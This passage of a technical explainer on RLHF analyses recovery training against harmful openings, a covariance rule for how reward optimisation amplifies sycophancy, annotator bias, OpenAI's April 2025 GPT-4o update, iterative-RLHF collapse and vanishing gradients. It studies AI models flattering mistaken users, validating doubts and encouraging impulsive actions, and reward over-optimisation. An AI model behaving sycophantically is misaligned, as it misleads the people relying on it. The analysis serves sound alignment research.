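Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 harmful instructions paired with refusals. Half the time, they placed between 1 and 100 tokens of a harmful answer before the refusal. To preserve the model's other behaviour, they also trained it on ordinary instructions. This training made the model differ much more from the base model at later tokens. The rate of harmful completions fell from 42.1% to 2.8% after a five-token harmful opening, and from 57.0% to 4.5% after a forty-token one. The model's win rate on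 AlpacaEval fell slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%.

That experiment compared the model before and after additional safety training, so some of the improvement could have come from seeing more refusals. In *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran a more controlled test with models that reason before answering. They trained two models with DAPO on the same prompts, but began some of one model's responses with flawed reasoning. This reasoning led towards compliance with harmful requests and unnecessary refusal of harmless ones. The reward depended only on the final answer, so the model had to correct the reasoning to score well.

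The table shows the percentage of safe responses to harmful requests, with and without unsafe reasoning at the start.

| Model and test | Before training | Ordinary DAPO | DAPO with flawed starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B, no supplied reasoning | 57.8% | 96.8% | 99.7% |
| Llama-8B, unsafe reasoning | 45.1% | 79.2% | 98.7% |
| Qwen-14B, no supplied reasoning | 68.7% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| Qwen-14B, unsafe reasoning | 49.2% | 80.5% | 98.1% |

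Ordinary DAPO also improved recovery considerably, so later tokens must have received some useful signal. This is consistent with Young's gradient formula, since a reasoning model can still change course before the final answer. Adding flawed starts removed most of the remaining failures without making the models refuse more harmless requests. On XSTest, a test of unnecessary refusals, Llama-8B's helpfulness rose from 78.0% with ordinary DAPO to 91.9%, while Qwen-14B's stayed at 96.8%.

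Starting responses to harmful requests with safe reasoning worked worse than ordinary DAPO, probably because the model could earn the reward just by continuing. Using flawed starts for every safety prompt worked less well than using them for some, because the model got no practice at beginning safely by itself. Peng and colleagues found that using flawed starts for half the prompts gave the best balance between safety and helpfulness.

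A fixed collection of bad starts may not cover the mistakes a model makes on its own. *Self-ReSET* (2026) makes this objection to earlier recovery training, noting that a model's errors are varied and change during training. Young's guarantee has the same limit, since it covers only the kinds of harmful openings that developers include in the penalty.

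## Which behaviours RLHF amplifies

Young's formula links the training signal at each token to the harm that follows from it. A similar rule holds for any measurable behaviour in whole responses. RLHF makes a behaviour more common if, among the responses the model already gives, those that show the behaviour tend to earn higher rewards.

The rule applies equally to good behaviours and to bad ones such as sycophancy, in which a model affirms what a user believes or hopes even when the user is wrong. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives the rule and uses it to connect sycophancy to annotators' choices.

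### The covariance rule

Suppose a user shows a model a business plan with an obvious arithmetic error and asks if the plan is ready for investors. A fifth of the reference policy's responses flatter the user by praising the plan, and the rest point out the error. Let *g* be 1 for a flattering response and 0 for a candid one, so the average of *g* is the share of flattering responses.

Because the optimal policy π* reweights each response by a factor of *e* to the power *r*/β, the average of *g* under π* is the reference policy's average of *g* times that factor, divided by Z(x), the average of the factor alone. Subtracting the original average of *g* gives

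$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[g]=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big(g,\;e^{r/\beta}\big)$$

The covariance is the average of the product minus the product of the averages. It is positive if flattering responses have a larger average factor than candid ones. The identity holds exactly at every β, and *g* can be any bounded quantity, such as the share of a response's lines that are bullet points.

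For a behaviour that is either present or absent, with a starting share of *p*, the right-hand side becomes

$$\frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1-m_0)}{Z(x)}$$

where *m₁* is the average of the factor among responses with the behaviour and *m₀* is the average among the others. Suppose every flattering response earns a reward of 1 and every candid one earns 0. At an optimisation pressure of 1, *m₁* is 2.72, *m₀* is 1 and Z(x) is 1.34. The share of flattering responses rises by 0.16 × 1.72/1.34, or about 0.20, from 20% to 40%.

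When the pressure is low, the factor is close to 1 + *r*/β, which gives a simpler approximation:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[g]\approx\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(g,r)=\frac{p(1-p)}{\beta}\,(\bar r_1-\bar r_0)$$

Here *r̄₁* and *r̄₀* are the average rewards of the two groups. At a pressure of 1, this approximation predicts a share of 36% instead of 40%. At a pressure of 0.1, both formulas give 21.6%. Shapira and colleagues use β for the pressure itself, so their formulas contain β*r* where the formulas here contain *r*/β.

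### Rare behaviours and rare rewards

The factor *p*(1 − *p*) is largest when a behaviour appears in half of all responses and is close to zero when the model almost never or almost always shows it. The table gives the share of responses that show the behaviour at the optimum for three starting points, each with a reward gap of 1.

| Starting share | Pressure 0.1 | Pressure 1 | Pressure 5 | Pressure 10 |
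|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.11% | 0.27% | 13% | 96% |
| 20% | 21.6% | 40% | 97% | >99.9% |
| 50% | 52.5% | 73% | 99% | >99.9% |

At a pressure of 1, a behaviour found in one response in a thousand gains less than 0.2 percentage points, although its odds grow by the same factor as those of more common behaviours. Shapira and colleagues infer that a model that is confident of the facts, whatever the user believes, is almost immune to amplification. The table shows that this holds only at low pressure. At a pressure of 10, which corresponds to β = 0.1, the same behaviour appears in most of the optimal policy's responses. A real run might never reach this optimum, because it can reinforce only the responses it samples.

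Greater pressure can also reverse the direction in which the average of *g* moves. As pressure rises, this average changes at a rate equal to the covariance of *g* and *r* under the optimal policy for the current pressure, not under the reference policy. If a few responses earn very high rewards, they hardly affect this covariance at low pressure but dominate it at high pressure.

The next table shows the share of flattering responses in three cases, all starting from 20%. The second and third adapt a counterexample by Shapira and colleagues.

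| Pressure | Flattery earns 1, candour 0 | Same, but 1% of candid responses earn 5 | Candour earns 1, flattery 0, but 1% of flattering responses earn 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 21.6% | 21.5% | 18.5% |
| 0.5 | 29% | 27% | 14% |
| 1 | 40% | 21.5% | 18.5% |
| 2 | 65% | 0.8% | 88% |

The last column is the most worrying. A developer who compared only average rewards would expect training to reduce flattery. It does at low pressure, but at a pressure of 2, a few flattering responses with very high rewards dominate. Ouyang and colleagues got their best results at pressures of 50 to 100, so an average reward gap may be a poor guide to the optimum of a typical RLHF objective.

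These figures describe the optimum at each pressure, not successive stages of a training run, which may stop well before its optimum. How quickly the model changes during a run depends partly on reward variance. In the last column, a model trained at a pressure of 2 could become less flattering and stay that way if it rarely sampled the flattering responses that receive a reward of 5.

### Picking the best of several responses

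A reward model can also amplify behaviours without any further training. In best-of-*N* sampling, the model writes *N* responses and the system returns the one with the highest reward. If *U(y)* is the share of the reference policy's responses that score no higher than *y*, the change in the average of *g* is

$$N\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big(g,\;U^{\,N-1}\big)$$

Best-of-*N* sampling returns the highest-scoring of *N* responses. If 80% of a model's responses are candid, the rest are flattering, and every flattering response outscores every candid one, it returns a candid response only when all *N* are candid. The share of flattering responses therefore rises from 20% to 1 − 0.8ᴺ, which is 59% for *N* = 4 and 97% for *N* = 16. The result depends only on how the responses rank, so even a tiny reward advantage can cause a large change in behaviour if it is consistent.

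Rare high rewards can reverse the effect here too. If 1% of the candid responses outscore all the flattering ones, the share of flattering responses is about 85% at *N* = 16 but 13% at *N* = 256.

Earlier experiments also found that optimising for a reward model can either increase or reduce sycophancy. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, studied the reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2. In best-of-*N* sampling from an earlier model, increasing *N* made responses less likely to adapt to the user's beliefs or repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, however, the model became more likely to repeat such mistakes and to give warmer feedback on texts that the user liked.

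The same reward model thus increased one kind of sycophancy under one procedure and reduced it under the other. The covariance rule allows this because the result depends on the starting model's responses, and the two procedures began with different models. Claude 2 was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so RLHF was not the only source of the behaviour.

### How annotators' choices become rewards

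Since Bradley-Terry reward gaps are the log-odds of annotators' preferences, a reward model that fits those preferences perfectly has an average gap between flattering and candid responses of

$$\bar r_1-\bar r_0=\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{P(y_1\succ y_0)}{1-P(y_1\succ y_0)}\right]$$

where *y₁* is a flattering response, *y₀* is a candid one, and the average runs over all such mixed pairs. The bias in question is a tendency to side with the user, whatever the user's position. A dataset with equal numbers of users on both sides of a debate can still contain it.

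The gap can be negative even when flattery wins most comparisons. Suppose 90% of flattering responses are good enough that annotators prefer each one to a candid response 60% of the time, but the other 10% are so crude that annotators choose them only 1% of the time. Flattery then wins 54% of all comparisons, but the average log-odds are 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09, so the reward model scores candid responses higher on average.

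Real reward models do not fit annotators perfectly. Shapira and colleagues show that if all preference probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ, the bias, measured in average log-odds, still produces a positive gap when it exceeds the model's average error on mixed pairs divided by δ(1 − δ). For probabilities between 10% and 90% and an average error of 2 percentage points, the bias would have to exceed 0.22, which corresponds to a preference of about 55.5%.

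Sharma and colleagues looked for such a bias in 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. They used GPT-4 to compare the responses on 23 features, then used a statistical model to estimate how each feature affected annotators' choices. Agreement with the user's views was consistently among the strongest predictors of which response annotators preferred, but truthfulness also made a response more likely to be preferred. A single feature changed that likelihood by at most about 6 percentage points.

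Even an effect of that size could matter. A preference of 56% corresponds to log-odds of 0.24. With nothing to offset it, this preference would raise the share of flattering responses from 20% to 24% at a pressure of 1 and to 74% at a pressure of 10. A reward for truthfulness would offset some or all of this increase when the user is wrong.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) separate justified from unjustified agreement in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They used a language model to grade how far responses in three preference datasets agreed with users. The table shows how often the preferred response agreed more with the user than the rejected one did, minus how often it agreed less.

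| Type of claim by the user | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6% | +8.6% | +1.5% |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |

In all three datasets, the two responses were most often equally agreeable, and much of the preference for agreement came from cases where the user was right. This is evidence against the idea that annotators generally reward flattery, but it does not rule out Shapira and colleagues' mechanism, which depends on prompts where the user is wrong. Chatbot Arena shows a substantial preference for agreement on some of those prompts. Bhattacharjee and colleagues add that a model could learn to associate agreement in general with reward from examples where the agreement was justified.

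Shapira and colleagues suggest that annotators may choose agreeable responses because they seem more supportive, or because the annotators share the user's misconception. They conjecture that this bias is strongest when the same person writes the prompt and judges the responses. The high figure for Chatbot Arena, where users vote on answers to their own prompts, fits this conjecture. But the datasets also differ in their prompts, models and instructions, so the comparison is weak evidence.

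Sycophancy can persist when an AI judge replaces human annotators. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had an AI judge score responses using rubrics that either emphasised or suppressed values such as supportiveness and empathy. After 1,000 steps of GRPO on Llama 3.2 3B, the rubrics that emphasised these values produced 2.95 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than those that suppressed them. The team had deliberately chosen values likely to favour sycophancy. When they chose values at random, the effects went in both directions.

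### Reward gaps in public reward models

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement with a mistaken user. They took prompts from a sycophancy test set that Sharma and colleagues had built from question-answering benchmarks such as TriviaQA and TruthfulQA. In some prompts the user hesitantly suggested an answer, and in others the user challenged the model's first answer by asking "Are you sure?"

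For each prompt, researchers generated 64 responses with instructions to support the user and 64 with instructions to be accurate and correct the user. They scored the responses with three public reward models of about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the average reward was higher for agreement than for correction. This proportion was similar for all three models and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer.

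Some of this gap may reflect style, because the instructions to support the user could have made the responses more confident or encouraging, and the experiment did not control for length or tone. The figure is therefore an estimate of how often these reward models prefer the agreeable set of responses, whatever the reason.

The researchers then tested whether the gaps predicted changes in behaviour by applying best-of-*N* sampling to a supervised fine-tuned Llama 3 8B model. As *N* increased, the model agreed with mistaken users more often on prompts with a positive gap and less often on prompts with a negative gap. Some relationship was to be expected, because the researchers used the same reward model to measure the gaps and select the responses. The result still shows that gaps measured on responses that other models were instructed to write also apply to responses that this model gives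 naturally.

A PPO-trained version of the same Llama 3 model was also more sycophantic than the SFT version across the full set of prompts. This is weaker evidence for the theory, because the team used an existing checkpoint instead of training one on the rewards they had measured.

Sycophancy can increase overall even if the reward favours candour on most prompts. Suppose flattery starts at 50% on a third of prompts, where its reward is 1 higher than candour's, and at 5% on the rest, where its reward is 1 lower. The small-pressure rule gives an average change of ⅓ × 0.25 − ⅔ × 0.0475, or about +0.05, per unit of pressure. The overall rate rises because flattery started closer to 50%, where probabilities shift most, on the prompts where the reward favoured it.

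### A penalty on agreement

Shapira and colleagues also derive a correction for training. They look for a policy that agrees with mistaken users no more often than the reference policy does, and that otherwise stays as close as possible, in KL divergence, to the ordinary RLHF optimum. There is exactly one such policy. Developers can obtain it by subtracting a penalty λ from the reward of every response that agrees with the user's false belief:

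$$\lambda=\max\left\{0,\;\beta\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

The penalty divides *m₁* by *e* to the power λ/β. Setting the result equal to *m₀* makes the difference *m₁* − *m₀* zero, so the share of agreeing responses stays the same. All agreeing responses lose the same amount of reward, so their probabilities relative to one another don't change.

In the simplest business plan example, the required penalty is 1 at any pressure. In the example where candid responses usually earn more but 1% of flattering responses earn 5, no penalty is needed at low pressure, but a penalty of 1.7 is needed at a pressure of 2. A penalty based on the average reward gap would be zero there and would not prevent flattery from increasing.

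The formula gives each prompt its own penalty, which would be impractical to calculate for large datasets and might not carry over to new prompts. Shapira and colleagues therefore propose a version with one penalty for all prompts that contain a false belief. This version keeps the average rate of agreement from rising, although agreement could still rise on some prompts and fall on others.

Both versions require a way to recognise agreement and to tell whether the user is wrong, because penalising all agreement would also discourage the model from agreeing with users who are right. If the detector makes mistakes, training could teach the model to agree in ways the detector misses, such as selective framing. The correction also leaves any sycophancy in the reference policy untouched. Shapira and colleagues did not test the correction, but they cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman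 in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-*N* sampling.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on 27 April to limit the problem, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

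OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its more detailed follow-up, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), said that the update combined several changes, including ones to memory and the freshness of the data, and that each had looked beneficial by itself. One change added a reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings had probably amplified the shift.

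The covariance rule shows how such a change could reverse the direction of training. If the total reward is a weighted sum of several signals, the average gap in reward between flattery and candour is the weighted sum of the gaps in each signal. Suppose, for illustration, that the primary signal is on average 0.5 lower for flattery than for candour, and user ratings are 1 higher. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the total reward is 0.2 lower for flattery, so a small amount of optimisation reduces flattery. Changing only the weights, to 0.6 and 0.4, makes the total reward 0.1 higher for flattery, so flattery increases.

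The two statements establish that OpenAI's training produced a more sycophantic model and that the company suspected its mix of rewards, but not that the user ratings caused the problem. OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment" and published no comparison of models trained with and without each change. It also gave no measurements of the reward gaps, so the case is consistent with the covariance rule but doesn't test it.

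The statements are more conclusive about why OpenAI released the update. Its offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy in its release process and went ahead. The A/B tests relied partly on the same kind of user ratings as the new reward signal, so if those ratings favoured flattery, the tests would probably have shared that bias.

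### When the reward model learns from the policy

So far the reward model has been fixed. In iterative RLHF, developers repeatedly collect new preference labels on the policy's latest responses and retrain the reward model on them. This should correct the reward model's mistakes on the policy's current kinds of response. But Gauthier, Bach and Jordan argue in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (2026) that it can also create a harmful feedback loop.

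The policy's responses earn rewards now and also become the data that shapes later rewards. Ordinary RLHF takes account only of the immediate reward. If the policy were optimised with both effects in mind, it would maximise

$$\tilde r(x,y)=r(x,y)+\bar g_r\cdot\mathcal I(x,y)$$

The vector 𝓘(x, y) is the change in the reward model's weights that would result from putting slightly more emphasis on the response *y* in retraining. The vector *ḡᵣ* measures how changing those weights would affect the average reward of the policy's responses. Their dot product therefore estimates how much giving *y* now would raise or lower rewards after retraining.

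The extra term is easier to understand in a simplified version, where the reward model learns from numerical ratings and the term includes only each response's effect on its own future score. The term is then proportional to −(r − U), where *r* is the reward model's score for the response and *U* is the response's true value. If the reward model gives a response 3 points but the true value is 1, retraining will lower the score, so the term penalises the response. The term favours responses that the reward model underrates.

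Without this correction, the policy moves towards responses that the reward model overrates. Retraining may fix those errors, but by then the policy may have moved on to others. Gauthier and colleagues call the resulting failure alignment collapse. Their proposed method, foresighted policy optimisation (FPO), adds an approximation of the missing term to the training objective.

The first test of FPO was a simulation with a known true value for every action. Ordinary iterative training initially approached the best action but then drifted away, while FPO reached it. A larger reward model largely prevented this drift, and so did keeping all past training data. Keeping only the latest 500 examples did not reliably help.

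They also trained Llama-3.2-1B for 500 rounds. In each round, the policy wrote eight responses and learned from the highest-scoring one. A separate model then compared the trained models' answers to 817 TruthfulQA questions. Excluding ties, an FPO version with access to the simulated annotator's true preferences won 63% of the comparisons with ordinary training. A more practical version, which estimated the correction from recent changes in the reward model, won 55%.

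This experiment is stronger evidence for FPO than for the claim that collapse is common in language models. It compared only the final models and did not show that ordinary training got worse over time. The simulated annotator was a copy of Llama-3.2-1B that rated responses by the probability it assigned to their wording, which is a poor substitute for human judgement. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that sycophancy is one result of the feedback loop, but only 59 of the questions were adversarial ones about deception or sycophancy. The practical version won 21 comparisons on those questions and lost 17, which is too close to show a benefit.

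Other evidence suggests that repeated retraining usually helps. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF on a 410-million-parameter model, using a much larger reward model in place of human annotators. After one round, pushing the policy far from its starting point made its true reward collapse. By the fourth round, the trained reward model's scores matched the simulated annotator's more closely, and over-optimisation had decreased but not disappeared. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds.

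The best results came from training the reward model on preference data from every round and restarting the policy from the SFT model each time. When Wolf and colleagues instead continued training the previous round's policy, it often failed to recover from earlier over-optimisation. Both studies suggest that keeping old preference data makes iterative RLHF more reliable.

Neither remedy addresses bias in the labels. Both studies treat the simulated annotator's preferences as the truth, so a reward model counts as better when it matches them more closely. If real annotators prefer flattery on some prompts, a more accurate reward model will reproduce that preference, and the covariance rule predicts that RLHF will amplify it.

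## Why some prompts and rewards are learned slowly in RLHF

The covariance rule describes the optimum of RLHF but doesn't predict how long training takes to reach it. In the business plan example, suppose the reward model gives candid responses a clearly higher reward, but the policy flatters the user in 999 of 1,000 responses. Training may make very little progress because nearly all sampled responses earn the same low reward.

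### Similar rewards, small gradients

Policy-gradient methods such as PPO and GRPO estimate how to change the weights so that the average reward rises. For a single prompt, and without the KL penalty, the gradient is

$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[r]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\big(r(x,y)-\bar r\big)\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\Big]$$

where *r̄* is the average reward of the policy's responses to that prompt. The strength of the push towards or away from a response depends on how far its reward is from this average. If all the likely responses earn about the same reward, every push is weak. This is true whether the shared reward is excellent or terrible.

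Reward variance measures this spread. It is the average of (r − r̄)² over the policy's responses, which is the covariance of the reward with itself. The covariance rule therefore implies that, as optimisation pressure rises, the average reward of the optimal policy grows at a rate equal to that policy's reward variance.

Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, were the first to identify low reward variance as a general cause of vanishing gradients in this kind of training. Their paper, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2024, proves that for rewards between −1 and 1

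$$\big\|\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[r]\big\|\le 6LJ\;\mathrm{Var}(r)^{1/3}$$

Here *L* is the length of the response in tokens, and *J* is an upper bound on how strongly the logits respond to changes in the weights. The same bound on the gradient holds for PPO at the start of each iteration. Researchers already knew that the gradient vanishes when a policy almost always gives the same response, but language models rarely do that. The new result also covers a policy that flatters the user in many different wordings, as long as they all get similar rewards.

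Adam, the usual optimiser, rescales the gradient of the whole batch, so a prompt with low reward variance still contributes little compared with the other prompts.

### A worked example with two responses

The simplest case is a prompt with two possible responses, each with its own adjustable logit. The table shows how long training takes to make the better response 90% likely, using exact gradients and no KL penalty. Time is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. The last column gives the time for SFT on the better response.

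| Starting chance of better response | Rewards | Reward variance | Gradient for its logit | Time, RL | Time, SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 and 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 6.6 | 5.1 |
| 50% | 0.51 and 0.49 | 0.0001 | 0.005 | 332 | 5.1 |
| 10% | 1 and 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 13 | 6.6 |
| 1% | 1 and 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 61 | 7.9 |
| 0.1% | 1 and 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 513 | 9.1 |

The rewards in the first two rows rank the responses in the same order, but training takes 50 times as long with the rewards in the second row. In the last two rows, the rewards are as far apart as in the first, and training is slow because the policy rarely produces the better response. SFT hardly slows down when the model gives the target response a low probability, because that is when its updates are largest.

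The second row has a tenth of the last row's variance but finishes sooner, so variance alone does not determine learning speed.

Razin, Zhou and colleagues prove a similar contrast for linear models with one correct answer per prompt. The time reinforcement learning needs grows at least in proportion to 1/variance, while the time SFT needs grows only with the logarithm of 1/variance.

### Evidence from small models

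The same paper looked for the effect in GRUE, a set of text-generation tasks, using GPT-2 and T5-base. Three of the seven datasets contained many prompts with low reward variance and low average reward. One was NarrativeQA, in which the model answers questions about a passage. The pretrained model often just continued the passage instead, so its responses all received low rewards.

PPO improved rewards less on prompts with low initial reward variance than on others. On NarrativeQA, the correlation between a prompt's initial reward spread and the change in its average reward was 0.48 for PPO and 0.05 for SFT. PPO also did worst relative to SFT on the datasets with more low-variance prompts.

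Reinforcement learning can be slow on low-variance examples even when the gradient is exact, so the slowness can't be explained by poor exploration alone, which could arise because PPO estimates its gradient from a few samples. In experiments on classification tasks with so few possible answers that the gradient could be calculated exactly, reinforcement learning still failed to reach a high reward on these examples in reasonable time, while SFT quickly reached the maximum.

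Raising the learning rate, raising the sampling temperature and adding a bonus for varied output also failed to help. On NarrativeQA, each gave a lower average training reward than ordinary PPO's 0.10, whereas running SFT first gave 0.54. A higher temperature makes the responses more varied, but there are so many possible texts that few of the extra ones are any better.

These models are small and old, and the study used no reward model trained on human preferences. The controlled tasks are still good evidence that low variance itself slows training.

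### A lower bound on training time

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that a gradient that is small at the start of training cannot grow quickly after a few steps. The reward variance can grow only at a rate proportional to its own 4/3 power, so a low variance stays low for some time. The higher derivatives of the objective vanish along with the gradient. The weights and the average reward therefore stay close to their starting values.

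For any language model that uses softmax, the time *T* needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount satisfies

$$T\ge\frac{C}{8L^2J^2}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(r)\big]\Big)^{-1/3}$$

where *C* is a number below 1 that depends on the size of the increase and on β. The variance is that of the reward model's scores, but the bound applies to any measure of reward, including what people really want.

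Changing the scores from 0 and 1 to 0.49 and 0.51 divides the variance by 2,500, which makes this minimum time about 14 times longer. The minimum is about 3 times longer when the policy samples the good response 1% of the time than when it samples it 50% of the time. The actual slowdowns in the table were larger, at 50 times and 9 times respectively.

Part of that difference comes from the method of proof. The gradient is an average of terms, each no larger than 2*LJ* times the distance of a reward from the average. The gradient's length is therefore at most 2*LJ* times the standard deviation of the reward, a tighter limit than the one above. Neither paper includes this step, but using it in the rest of the argument changes the exponent from −1/3 to −1/2, which makes the ratio for the two pairs of scores 50, as in the table.

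With either exponent, the bound is useful for seeing how training time scales, but not for predicting how long a run will take. At 512 tokens, the maximum in the paper's experiments, 8*L*² is about 2 million, so the guaranteed minimum time is tiny.

The bound also averages the variance over all the training prompts, because the prompts share the model's weights. A prompt whose responses all score alike could still improve through training on other prompts. To get a result for individual prompts, Razin, Wang and colleagues analyse tabular policies, which have a separate logit for every response to every prompt, so training on one prompt doesn't affect the others. For these policies, the minimum time depends on the individual prompt's variance raised to the power −1/2.

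### Why an accurate reward model can be slow

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of response pairs that it ranks correctly. Accuracy doesn't measure how far apart the scores are, but the gradient depends on those gaps.

Razin, Wang and colleagues prove that, for any starting tabular policy, some perfectly accurate reward model makes training arbitrarily slow, while some very inaccurate one makes it fast. The accurate model ranks everything correctly but gives almost identical scores to all the responses the policy is likely to produce. The inaccurate one gives a high score to one good response and ranks all the others in reverse. With ten possible responses, it ranks only 9 of the 45 pairs correctly, yet it quickly makes the good response more likely. The time this takes is at most proportional to 1/*p*, where *p* is that response's starting probability.

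This theorem shows what can happen but doesn't establish what is typical. At almost any level of accuracy, some reward models train a policy quickly and others slowly. Accuracy matters more as training goes on, since an inaccurate reward model eventually leads to over-optimisation. In best-of-*N* sampling, which uses only the reward model's ranking of responses, no reward model can beat a perfectly accurate one.

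A second theorem for tabular policies shows that the best reward model depends on the policy. A reward model that gives a high score to only one good answer works well for a policy that often produces that answer. If the policy almost never produces it, all the likely responses get the same score and training stalls.

### Comparing reward models

To test these ideas, Razin, Wang and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B on UltraFeedback prompts with RLOO, which compares each response with others to the same prompt. They used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as a stand-in for people's true preferences. They trained five reward models on ArmoRM's labels, varying how many of the training pairs came from the policy. They made a sixth by dividing ArmoRM's scores by 1,000 on half of the prompts, which doesn't change how the responses to each prompt are ranked.

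| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy, policy's responses | Accuracy, UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of pairs from the policy | 0.63 | 66% | 63% |
| 75% | 0.62 | 66% | 73% |
| 50% | 0.56 | 64% | 76% |
| 25% | 0.44 | 62% | 75% |
| 0% | 0.31 | 59% | 76% |
| ArmoRM with shrunken scores | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM (true reward) | 0.26 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the perfectly accurate reward model with shrunken scores raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate models. In the first couple of epochs, training on one of the imperfect models even raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself. That lead disappeared with longer training, as the true reward levelled off sooner under the imperfect models and sometimes fell. Policies trained on the accurate models also drifted less from the starting policy to reach a given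 true reward.

Across the six reward models, variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the rise in true reward after one epoch. Accuracy on the policy's own responses had a correlation of −0.28, and an average of variance and accuracy had a correlation of 0.94. The negative correlation is weak evidence about accuracy in general, because there were only six models and one was built to be accurate but slow to learn from.

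The link between variance and true reward was also weaker in other runs. It fell to 0.41 for Pythia-1B, and to 0.26 when that model's SFT stage used the reward models' training data. In that case the five trained reward models had similar variances, between 0.69 and 0.76, so variance could explain little of the difference in true reward.

The team then compared four public reward models of 2 to 8 billion parameters, using them to train Pythia and Llama-3.2 policies of up to about 3 billion. The reward model that produced the largest gain in true reward differed between policies. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy in the main comparison and produced the largest rise in its own score, but the true reward did not rise to match because the model was inaccurate. A developer choosing a reward model would need to measure both variance and accuracy on responses from the policy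 they intend to train.

### What rescaling rewards changes

Razin, Wang and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that scaling up the rewards to increase a low variance did not change the pattern of results. Multiplying all the rewards by ten multiplies their variance by a hundred, but when the true gradient is close to zero, random variation between samples can dominate the gradient estimate, and scaling amplifies this noise as well.

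To make the reward models comparable, each model's scores were normalised by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation over 5,000 responses to 500 prompts. The total variance is then 1, so each variance in the table is the share that lies between responses to the same prompt. For ArmoRM, this is about a quarter, and the rest comes from differences in average score between prompts, which don't help the policy learn which response to prefer.

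They also tried dividing the rewards by the typical spread within a prompt instead, which gives every reward model the same average variance. Training speed still correlated with the original variances. The time bound can't explain this, because it depends only on the average variance. How the variance is distributed over prompts, or how noisy the gradient estimates are, may also matter.

The original form of GRPO makes a similar adjustment for each prompt separately. It divides each response's difference from the group average by the group's standard deviation. For a group of two, scores of 0.51 and 0.49 therefore produce the same advantages as scores of 1 and 0, namely +1 and −1. This removes the slowdown in the second row of the two-response table, but a gap of 0.02 then affects training as much as a gap of 1, even if it is just noise in the reward model.

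The division helps much less when the good response is rare. If the policy produces it 1% of the time, only 7.7% of groups of eight contain it. In the other groups every reward is the same, so the policy learns nothing from them. Averaged over all groups, the push towards this response is about 18 times weaker than for a response the policy starts out producing 50% of the time. Without the division, it would be 25 times weaker.

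### How updates spread through the model

Reward variance limits the size of the signal from each prompt. How that signal then changes predictions elsewhere depends on the similarity factor in Ren and Sutherland's formula. Tomihari (2026), in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, extends their formula to reinforcement learning, where the reward multiplies the contribution of each sampled response, and splits the similarity factor (the kernel) into two parts:

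$$\mathcal K(x_o,x_u)=(h_o\cdot h_u)\,I+W\,\frac{\partial h_o}{\partial\theta}\Big(\frac{\partial h_u}{\partial\theta}\Big)^{\!\top}W^\top$$

Here *h_u* and *h_o* are the embeddings of the training text and the observed text, *W* is the output layer, *I* is the identity matrix and θ is the weights in the rest of the network. The first part is the effect of changing the output layer. The second is the effect of changing the embeddings, and it also depends on *W*.

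The first part distinguishes poorly between contexts. Embeddings of different prompts pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.61 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.66 in Qwen2.5-3B. Tomihari proves that if the dot products are never negative, this part of the update favours the rewarded token over all others in every context, even where it does not fit.

Tomihari argues that rewarding tokens the model already tends to produce makes the model more confident and its output less varied. This argument is incomplete, because if every response earned the same positive reward, the pushes towards common and rare tokens would cancel on average, as they do in the gradient formula. For the model to become more confident, the rewards have to favour some responses over others, and rewarding a rare response initially makes the output more varied.

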